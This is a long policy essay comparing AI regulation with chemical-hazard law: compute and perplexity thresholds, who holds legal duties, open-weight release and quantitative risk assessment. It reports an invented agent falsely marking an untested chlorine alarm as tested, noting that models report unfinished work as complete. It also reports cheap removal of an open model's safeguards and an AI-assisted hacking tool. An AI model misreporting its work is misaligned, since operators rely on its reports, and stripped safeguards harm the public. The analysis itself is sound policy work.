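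Two years later, Hooker's prediction about the drift looks right. But much of the case for using compute as a filter still holds, because no other measure is as easy to know in advance. California legislators gave weight to this in their criteria for reviewing the law's definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but has a mixed record on the third. An auditor with a developer's computing bills could verify the number, but outside experts without them had been overestimating Anthropic's compute.

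Seveso's thresholds are also only a filter. A site doesn't go from safe to dangerous when its chlorine stock rises from 24 tonnes to 25. But these thresholds misclassify sites less often than compute thresholds misclassify models. A compute threshold that misses dangerous models has to be lowered, which burdens more people.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to those costs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that a federal line at 10^25 would be about 100 times below the compute of leading models, and that large laboratories could afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals. The point about smaller rivals is sound, since much of the cost of writing a safety framework is the same for a company of any size. The 100-fold claim is weaker after Kaplan's disclosure. If models that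 advanced the frontier used fewer than 10^26 operations, they exceeded the proposed line by less than a factor of ten.

### Revenue, tests and perplexity

Company size addresses Sacks's complaint more directly, which is why SB 53 already uses it. The legislature raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill. Another option is spending, which accountants can verify. A Michigan bill would drop compute entirely and cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

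Revenue, though, measures a company's ability to pay for compliance rather than the hazard it holds. Sixty tonnes of chlorine would be just as deadly if a small family firm owned it, and Seveso makes no allowance for turnover. A start-up with little revenue could release a very capable open-weight model. Spending tracks the hazard more closely, but a spending threshold, like a compute threshold, becomes outdated because the money needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.

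Tests of what a model can do are the closest measure of its danger. They would be the natural basis for the upper tier of an AI law, as developers already assume in their own frameworks. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and the results need considerable interpretation (a later section examines them as evidence). A developer that has to test a model thoroughly to find out whether the law covers it has also already done much of what the law would require.

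In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that would automatically account for better algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by how well the models predict text they have never seen. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

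Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Training compute, measured as a count of operations, would reflect this jump only if it came from larger training runs.

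Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross a limit on the measure until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. This is stricter than a Seveso threshold, which a site may cross if it takes on more duties. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

Kaplan replied on behalf of Anthropic with the company's loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 supports the first point, since a limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning brings its own alignment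 problems, so a limit that encouraged it could make models harder to trust.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.5, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would solve this, provided that every company used the same text.

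Gaming is the more serious problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that appear in the test. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, and some training changes made for legitimate reasons could also raise perplexity. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, then advance very quickly if someone lifted or broke it. They still favour the proposal because an imperfect standard can be amended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

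Perplexity seems suited to checking whether a regulator's compute threshold has gone stale, which is less demanding than deciding when a company must stop. Developers above a low compute threshold could report their loss on a shared text that the regulator keeps secret. They would have to notify the regulator because of the compute they used, but would take on heavier duties only on the basis of capability tests. The regulator would also need the power to bring in models that the compute threshold missed, and to change the threshold when the evidence changed. The EU already has most of these powers, and California has an annual report.

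### Does AI have an inventory to cut?

The tonnage rule also gives companies a reason to make their sites less dangerous. If the chlorine company reduced its stock from 60 tonnes to 24, it would leave the upper tier, and the largest possible release would fall by 60%. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz titled a 1978 article on this principle "What you don't have, can't leak". Companies can abuse the rule by keeping less on site and taking more deliveries, which moves some of the risk onto the road. But most of the time, the cheapest way to avoid the law's heavier duties also improves safety.

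Compute thresholds do not have this property. A developer that uses a better algorithm to cut a training run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 drops below California's threshold, but its model is just as capable and just as hazardous.

The closest AI equivalents to using a smaller storage tank are leaving detailed texts on engineering viruses out of the training data, building a narrow model for a narrow task, and keeping fewer copies of the weights so that thieves have fewer places to steal them from. These measures remove some of the danger instead of containing it, though each has limits. A determined user may supply the missing texts, and customers pay for general-purpose models because they are general. None of these measures would noticeably change the number of operations used in training.

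A law can still give credit for choices that make a model less dangerous if it considers more than training compute. The EU's threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and a supplier above it may argue that its model's characteristics mean it does not pose such risk. A company that trained a large model solely to predict the weather might never need that exception, because its model would not be general-purpose. A company that had removed dangerous biological knowledge from a general-purpose model could seek the exception, but it would have to convince the Commission that the knowledge was gone and that the model posed no other systemic risk. SB 53 has no such exception for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

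## Who holds the duty when the hazard is not at one site?

Once a hazard crosses the legal threshold, someone has to be responsible for it. At the chlorine site, the company running the plant is responsible. But an AI model may pass through several companies before anyone uses it, and if its weights are public, no company controls all the copies.

### Why chemical law chooses the operator

COMAH puts its duties on the operator, the person or company in control of the establishment. The establishment is the whole location, including shared pipes and storage.

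If a contractor's welder damages a chlorine pipe, the operator is still responsible for the site, although the contractor has its own duties under general safety law. The operator chose the contractor, issued the permit for the work and could have stopped the job. It can also read the gauges, replace a worn valve and shut the plant. Because one company can monitor and control the danger, the authority knows whom to question before an accident and prosecute after one.

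Several companies often share the work offshore, but British law names one duty holder for each installation. The duty holder is the operator for a production platform and the owner for a mobile drilling rig. The owner knows the rig better than the oil companies that hire it for a few months at a time. The company licensed to extract the oil has separate duties. It must make sure that the operator it appoints is capable, and it is liable for environmental damage, so it gains little by appointing a careless operator to save money.

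### One model and five parties

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that runs in a cloud company's data centres. A start-up fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples of industrial maintenance work. A water company buys the result and deploys it as an agent, a system that takes actions by itself, with permission to edit maintenance records. One of the water company's engineers tells the agent to clear the backlog, and it marks an untested chlorine alarm as tested.

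| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can stop | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test results and some customer use | The model and its safeguards | Access, for one customer or for all | Loses sight and control of the copies |
| Cloud host | How much computing a customer uses, but usually not what for | Very little | The computers it rents out | May be any host, or none if the user owns the hardware |
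| Start-up | Its training examples and tests | How the model behaves in its product | Sales and support | Can also remove the safeguards |
| Water company | Which records and equipment the agent can reach | The agent's permissions | The agent on its own network | Keeps the same powers |
| Engineer | The instruction and the reported result | The instruction | The task in progress | Keeps the same powers |

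The developer may know from its tests that the model sometimes reports unfinished work as complete, but not that the water company has connected it to the records for a chlorine alarm. The water company doesn't know about the tests. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen this gap, because some risks arise only when a model is used with particular tools in a particular workplace. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

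Like the plant operator, the developer does have the power to shut everything down, because it can withdraw the model from everybody. But that would also cut off every other customer, including any hospital that relies on the model. A developer will hesitate to do this over one false maintenance record, and probably should. The water company can disconnect its own agent with much less disruption.

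### When anyone can download the model

If the developer publishes the weights instead, the start-up can download them and have no further contact with the developer. The water company can still disconnect its agent, so this accident is not much harder to stop. Publishing the weights matters much more when the user is the danger, because an attacker who runs a copy on their own computers is developer, host and deployer at once and has no reason to stop.

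The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite public reports that several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea suffered breaches within days of each other in autumn 2026. The attacker reportedly used a free Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A supplier of faulty valves could ask its customers to return them, but DeepSeek could not retrieve the copy of the model the attacker already had, even if it corrected the next one.

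Removing a published model's safeguards is also cheap. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the committees' evidence on the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. The model originally refused roughly 95% of dangerous requests, but it refused only 3% to 6% after modification at an estimated cost of $4,400.

### Whom the law holds responsible

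The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. If a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the developer is still the provider, not the repository. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) proposes that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

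For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the line is therefore 1.2 × 10^25. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A modifier that crosses the line has to document only its own changes. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

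The rule spares a university that adapts a large model to Estonian the paperwork required of a frontier developer, but it is a poor guide to danger. If chips rent for $2 an hour and perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the $4,400 cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model buys about 3.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly a thousandth of the Commission's substitute figure. The Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

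The Commission shifts the duty on the grounds that the original provider can't foresee what a very large modification will do. By the same reasoning, the original provider should foresee what small ones will do. Anyone who publishes weights can expect somebody to remove the safeguards, and can test in advance what the model does without them.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) concentrates duties even more on the original developer and gives none to the host, deployer or user. To count as a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a second trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above California's threshold, but on a plain reading neither company is a frontier developer. In Europe, the second company would become a provider because it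 used 83% as much compute as the first.

Both laws are also weaker before release, when the developer most resembles a chemical operator because it controls the model, the computers and the staff who use them. The European guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the Union. A laboratory's use of a new model only for its own research may not count. But if the laboratory plans to sell the model in Europe, its duty to assess systemic risk begins with the main training run. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes the model available to third parties, and leaves internal use to the developer's framework and periodic summaries.

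*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on research warning that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, with wide permissions, to help build the next generation. Regulators might not know these models exist. Under COMAH, a company could not fill a tank with chlorine and delay its full safety report until its first sale.

### Chinese models in American companies

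On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers for customer support, and one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

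This leaves American regulators with little power over whoever trained the models. A foreign chemical company needs an importer, whom regulators can find, but Alibaba needed only to put a file on the internet. The chairs compare the problem to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Officials could physically locate that equipment, but a model inside a product can be harder to find. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

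The European guidelines partly answer this question. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the European market, a company that builds the model into a product sold in Europe becomes the provider. If the developer has not excluded Europe, it remains the provider, and the Commission has to enforce the duty abroad, for example in Hangzhou or Beijing.

The chairs propose controls on the companies that American law can reach. Their recommendations include an AI "bill of materials", which is an inventory of the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The inventory is a good idea wherever a model comes from. DoorDash said replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, so a company that learns of a serious flaw needs to know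 at once where the model is used.

The bar reflects a different concern, that Chinese developers may have built in weaknesses. Senator Tom Cotton, who wants a similar ban, argues in a letter quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* that auditing gives only limited assurance against hidden backdoors. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the models out of a power station's control room, but it doesn't address an attacker who wants a capable model and doesn't care who made it. The chairs also want an American open-weight programme, whose models could not be recalled either.

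### Making suppliers responsible

Product law deals with hazards that leave the site. Section 6 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 covers anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies equipment or substances for use at work. They must make the product safe so far as is reasonably practicable, test it, tell customers how to use it safely, and warn them if a serious risk is discovered later. Parliament would probably have to extend the section to AI models, because it wrote the definitions with machinery and chemicals in mind.

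The duty on importers would close the gap in the European rule. Any company that brought a foreign model into commercial use would take on the supplier's duties, regardless of what, if anything, the developer had said about the market. DoorDash would then have to assess 25 model families or, more likely, reduce the number it uses.

European chemical supply law also requires suppliers and customers to inform each other. The supplier provides a safety data sheet, and for many hazardous substances the sheet also describes the uses the supplier has assessed. A customer with a different use generally has to assess that use itself, and must tell the supplier about any new hazard it discovers. In the water company's case, the developer would disclose that its model sometimes reports unfinished work as complete. The start-up would assess how this could affect alarm tests and report any failures to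 the developer.

The EU has begun to build something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2026 amendment that requires the original supplier of an AI system to give documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing to customers who change the system's purpose so that it becomes legally "high-risk". This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers should not make such a change, which gives suppliers a reason to forbid changes they don't expect to prevent. Most of the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

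A supplier can also promise less in a data sheet for a model than in one for a chemical. Chlorine has the same boiling point in every customer's tank, but the vending-machine agent behaved differently when it moved to another office. Under supply duties, the supplier would have to tell the water company what to look for, but the company would still have to do its own checks.

### Putting one company in the lead

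British construction law shows how to share duties while keeping clear who holds each one. When several contractors work on a project, the client must appoint a principal contractor to plan and coordinate safety on the site, but the other contractors keep their own duties. A client that fails to appoint one must carry out the role itself.

For an AI agent, the natural lead duty holder is the company that gives it access to equipment, money or records. A water company, for example, can limit its agent's permissions and switch it off, and is already responsible for the safety of its works. Like an offshore licence holder, it would have to satisfy itself that its suppliers were competent. The developer would remain responsible for defects in the model, which the water company can't repair.

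This arrangement is weak when the lead duty holder lacks bargaining power. A building client can inspect the site and dismiss a contractor, but a small clinic can't inspect a frontier developer's training methods or negotiate its contract. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes pushed responsibility for risk on to users who had little practical control over it. A lead duty holder needs a legal right to information from its suppliers, or it will end up in the same position as those users. The arrangement also offers no protection against the bank hacker, who won't comply with it.

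### A duty before irreversible release

No single company can stop an open-weight model once its weights are published. Regulators of genetically modified crops have a similar problem, since nobody can recall pollen once it has spread. Under European law, developers need official consent before they release a modified organism into the environment, and they are expected to move in steps from contained experiments to wider release.

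A comparable duty for AI could apply only to the most capable models. The developer would test the model with its safeguards removed, offer it on its own servers for some months, and publish the weights only if the results were acceptable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Such a power would matter most for open weights, because the authorities can order a company to withdraw a model it runs itself even after release.

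Kierans and colleagues would rely more on liability. A nuclear operator is liable for harm that third parties cause if its own security was inadequate, and they argue that AI companies should also remain responsible when others misuse their systems. This suits cases where weights are stolen and better security could have prevented the harm. But if it applied to weights that developers publish deliberately, it could effectively ban publication by anyone who could not afford the damages, including most universities.

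Open research has a strong claim to protection. With the weights, outside scientists can study a model's internal workings, repeat each other's experiments and test safety methods that a company's paid service would not allow. The EU partly accepts this argument and exempts open-source models from several documentation duties, unless they carry systemic risk. A release duty limited to models that carry systemic risk would not affect most academic work. It would still affect researchers who study the most capable models, and supervised access to unpublished weights would be only a partial substitute, because the developer would decide who gets access.

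Another objection is that a country acting alone would mainly restrict its own developers. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a comparison the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. If American developers had to hold back, more companies might choose Qwen, as Airbnb did. The committees describe Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a model deemed too dangerous for general release, and report that China's Zhipu published a model with comparable ability to build cyberattacks about five months later. Five months is long enough to repair much vulnerable software if its maintainers get early access, but keeping the capability out of circulation for longer would have required a similar duty in China.

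## Can AI risk be calculated and judged low enough?

Requiring developers to test a model before publishing its weights does not settle what result would be good enough. Chemical companies answer the equivalent question by estimating how likely each accident is and how many people it would kill, then comparing the estimate with limits on acceptable risk and with the cost of reducing the risk further. AI researchers have begun to develop methods for estimating risk, but no government has set limits on acceptable AI risk.

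### Calculating the risk from a chlorine leak

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) calculates how often accidents would happen and how much harm they would do. Suppose the chlorine site on the edge of the English town receives 100 tanker deliveries a year, and its engineers want to know the danger from a broken transfer hose. The site's figures below are invented but realistic in size.

The engineers start with failure records from similar sites. If a hose breaks completely once in 250,000 deliveries, 100 deliveries a year give 0.0004 breaks a year, or one every 2,500 years. An automatic valve should then stop the flow. If the valve sticks one time in ten, a large release happens 0.00004 times a year, or once every 25,000 years.

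Next, they use a dispersion model to calculate the concentration of the gas at each place and time from the release rate, the wind speed and the turbulence of the air. Chlorine is heavier than air, so the cloud spreads along the ground. Researchers can check such models against real releases. In 2015 and 2016, an American government programme released tonnes of chlorine in the Utah desert and measured how it spread.

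The engineers then estimate the harm from the concentration. For chlorine, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calculates the dose by squaring the concentration in parts per million and multiplying by the minutes of exposure. A dose of 484,000, such as ten minutes at 220 parts per million (220² × 10), kills about half the people who receive it. Halving the concentration cuts the dose to a quarter, so going indoors and closing the windows helps a great deal.

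Suppose the wind blows toward a particular garden a fifth of the time, and a hose that broke then would deliver this dose there. For someone who was always in the garden, the yearly risk of death from a broken hose is 0.00004 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.000004, or four in a million. The engineers repeat this calculation for every other release on their list and add the results to get the individual risk at that spot.

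The engineers also calculate societal risk, because individual risk does not show whether one accident would kill two people or 200. They count the people under each possible cloud, then add up the frequencies of all the outcomes that would kill at least 10 people, at least 50, and so on. They plot these totals as an FN curve, a graph of frequency (F) against number of deaths (N).

The results are less exact than they look. In a European project that ended in 2002, seven teams analysed the same ammonia plant and estimated very different frequencies for the same accidents. HSE warns that accident records can mislead if the sample is too small or the technology has changed. But hoses break often enough across the industry for engineers to count the failures and correct a bad estimate.

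### How low is low enough?

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) sets out Britain's limits. HSE regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, as unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity. For both groups, it regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. In between, people may have to tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, but only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The risk in the garden, at four in a million, falls in this middle region.

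HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE generalised this figure from a political judgement about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk from them, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE describes its limits as guidelines and says that this one applies directly only to major industrial installations.

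HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the limit to other numbers of deaths by assuming that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. On that assumption, an accident killing 100 people is intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year, and one killing 500 above 1 in 50,000. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of casualties as the original limit but gives no frequency.

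The ALARP test comes from a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine owner must make a "computation", weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The House of Lords added in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990) that the likelihood of the harm is important in this comparison.

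Companies seldom have to do the full calculation. HSE expects them to follow recognised good practice whatever their risk estimates are, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reserves formal cost-benefit analysis mainly for high hazards and new situations. For a high hazard, the test in the COMAH guidance comes down to what more the company could do and why it has not done it.

Whether a risk is low enough usually depends on the cost of reducing it further. Under UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft checklist of HSE's views, a company may reject a safety measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". The factor is at least 1 and rises with the risk. The COMAH guidance mentions a suggested maximum of 10, but says that how the factor should rise is still unclear. The guidance values each death averted at about £1.65 million in 2008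 prices.

Suppose the chlorine company could fit a second shut-off valve for £3,600 a year, and the valve would prevent 90% of the remaining large releases, or 0.000036 releases a year. If a release kills ten people on average, the valve averts 0.00036 deaths a year, worth £720 at £2 million per death. The cost is five times the benefit. An inspector would probably still tell the company to fit the valve if the risk were near the top of the middle region, but the company might be able to refuse if it were near the bottom. In a real assessment, the benefits would also include avoiding the evacuations and food bans that HSE counts.

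### What takes the place of physics

An AI model has no equivalent of the hose records or the dispersion equations. In older industries, engineers break a system into parts and combine the parts' failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this does not work for modern AI systems, because nobody can divide them into components with known failure rates and they may fail in ways their designers never considered. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down the assumptions behind each estimate.

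In an early proposal, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared limits on compute, capabilities and risk itself. They thought a limit on risk would be best in principle, because it would stop developers from deciding what was acceptable after seeing the results. But they considered AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They advised developers to choose a risk limit first, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on capability tests.

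Researchers who have since tried to produce the estimates mostly start with a threat, such as a criminal group demanding a ransom from a small company. They estimate how often the group attacks and how likely it is to succeed without AI. Then they estimate the "uplift", which is how much a model with given test scores would improve the group's chances.

| Question | Chlorine release | AI-assisted attack |
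|---|---|---|
| How often does it start? | Deliveries a year and recorded hose failures | Number of attackers and attempts a year, from patchy intelligence and expert opinion |
| How likely is it to succeed? | Chance that the valve sticks and the wind blows towards people | Chance of completing each step of the attack, given success in the step before |
| What does the hazard add? | Gas concentration, from a dispersion model | Uplift, from experts' interpretation of test scores |
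| How much harm follows? | Dose and number of people exposed | Damage from each successful attack |

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) estimated only the uplift step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They showed cybersecurity experts five puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that had taken human teams from a few minutes to many hours to solve. They asked the experts to imagine a model that could solve a given puzzle but none harder, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to create working malware. The starting probability without AI was 25%. The experts raised it to between 30% and 35% for the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

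The experts disagreed widely, and only seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what was being asked. The 25% was also an estimate, made by professional forecasters.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out the same group's complete method in six steps. The analysts choose scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then select test results that could indicate uplift, ask experts what those results imply for each part, and combine the answers. For the last step, a computer draws a random value for each part from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The output is a range of estimates for yearly damage.

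*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, nine experts gave estimates, discussed their reasons and revised their figures. Because this took a lot of expert time, the researchers also had a language model play five different experts, and used its answers for the other eight.

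In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so if two groups differ by a factor of two on each of four quantities, always in the same direction, their totals differ by a factor of 16. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

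Some of the other results are odd. For example, the calculation showed AI reducing the risk of espionage by the most capable attackers. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts expecting clumsy AI tools to get in the way, and partly to those experts giving narrower ranges than the original data, which removed the rare, very costly attacks from the average. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, which is hard when one says "significant" and another says "moderate".

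*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list the remaining obstacles to calculating AI risk. Most risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. The estimates may also be too low, because analysts can model only some of the ways an attack might happen. The hardest problem is checking the estimates, because the AI catastrophes they describe have not happened, so there are no records like the ones an insurer can use to check a flood model.

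According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice accepts risk estimates in numbers, words or a mixture of the two. A developer could therefore report a risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and an official could not tell whether "unlikely" meant one in ten or one in 10,000.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure some of the inputs directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The safety classifiers that normally screen requests to these models were switched off. Over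 eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with no human guidance.

The main measure was success in three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), although this difference could have been chance. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

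With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is still useful to a risk modeller because its top is less than four times its bottom, which is far narrower than the disagreement over ransomware.

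The trial also provides a rare check on expert opinion. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three tasks. Their predictions were about twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times the actual rate for the AI group. They overestimated the danger here, but experts could just as easily underestimate it on another question.

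We can infer little from the result about the risk in December 2026. The models date from the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues say that their figures may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They also simplified some tasks, supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. Some of these choices made the work easier than a real attempt, while the ban on outside help and on study at home made it harder. Above all, the trial measured only one of the numbers needed to calculate the risk. It could not show how many people would try to make a weapon, or how far a pathogen would spread.

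### One safeguard and three answers

An invented example shows how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each success would kill 50 people. Suppose also that experts think a new model would raise each group's chance of success by 0.001 (0.1 percentage points). The model would then cause 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 extra attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average.

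If the experts' individual estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01, the model would cause between 0.002 and 0.2 extra attacks a year, or between one every 500 years and one every five years.

The developer could halve this extra risk by spending £10 million a year to check the identity and purpose of everyone who asks for advanced help with virology. The ALARP test compares this cost with the value of the deaths averted, again at £2 million each.

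| | Lowest estimate | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in each group's chance of success | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Extra attacks a year | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Deaths averted by the safeguard each year | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Value of those deaths | £100,000 | £1 million | £10 million |
| Cost divided by benefit | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The developer can refuse the safeguard if the lowest estimate is right, because the cost is then grossly disproportionate, but must adopt it if the highest is right. The middle estimate falls exactly on the suggested maximum factor of 10. The same legal duty can therefore lead to opposite decisions depending only on which expert the developer believes.

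HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year (0.0002), and even the lowest estimate is ten times higher. HSE expects companies to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost, so it seems the developer would have to act whichever expert was right.

But the limit applies to a single industrial site, and people use a frontier model all over the world. If 1,000 chemical sites were each exactly at the limit, together they would cause an average of 0.2 such accidents a year, the same as the highest estimate for the AI model. The judgement therefore depends on whether a model is more like one factory or a whole industry, and a legislature would have to decide that before HSE's limit could be applied to AI.

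### Can the duty work without a reliable number?

British law deals with part of the problem by making the company prove gross disproportion. A developer whose own experts put the ratio anywhere between 1 and 100 has not proved it, so it would have to adopt the safeguard. This is a sensible rule for a company that wants to introduce a new hazard, but it has two weaknesses. Developers could choose experts who give low estimates, a temptation that Koessler and colleagues foresaw. And if wide uncertainty always counted against the developer, it would have to adopt almost any proposed safeguard and could no longer use the test to judge when it had done enough. A regulator could fix the first weakness by appointing the experts itself, but the second is harder to fix without better evidence.

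Defenders of rough numbers reply that decisions often need only a ranking of the options. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree about the total damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. In the invented example, if another safeguard also cost £10 million but removed only a quarter of the extra risk, checking users would be the better choice at every estimate in the table, because the uncertain figure affects both options equally.

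This doesn't work when the safeguards address different threats. A developer choosing between virology checks and better detection of cyberattacks has to compare two uncertain risks, and the ranking could depend on which experts it consults. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best option is good enough. To judge that, a regulator needs to know how high the risk could be, but Jackson and colleagues think many current methods give something closer to a minimum.

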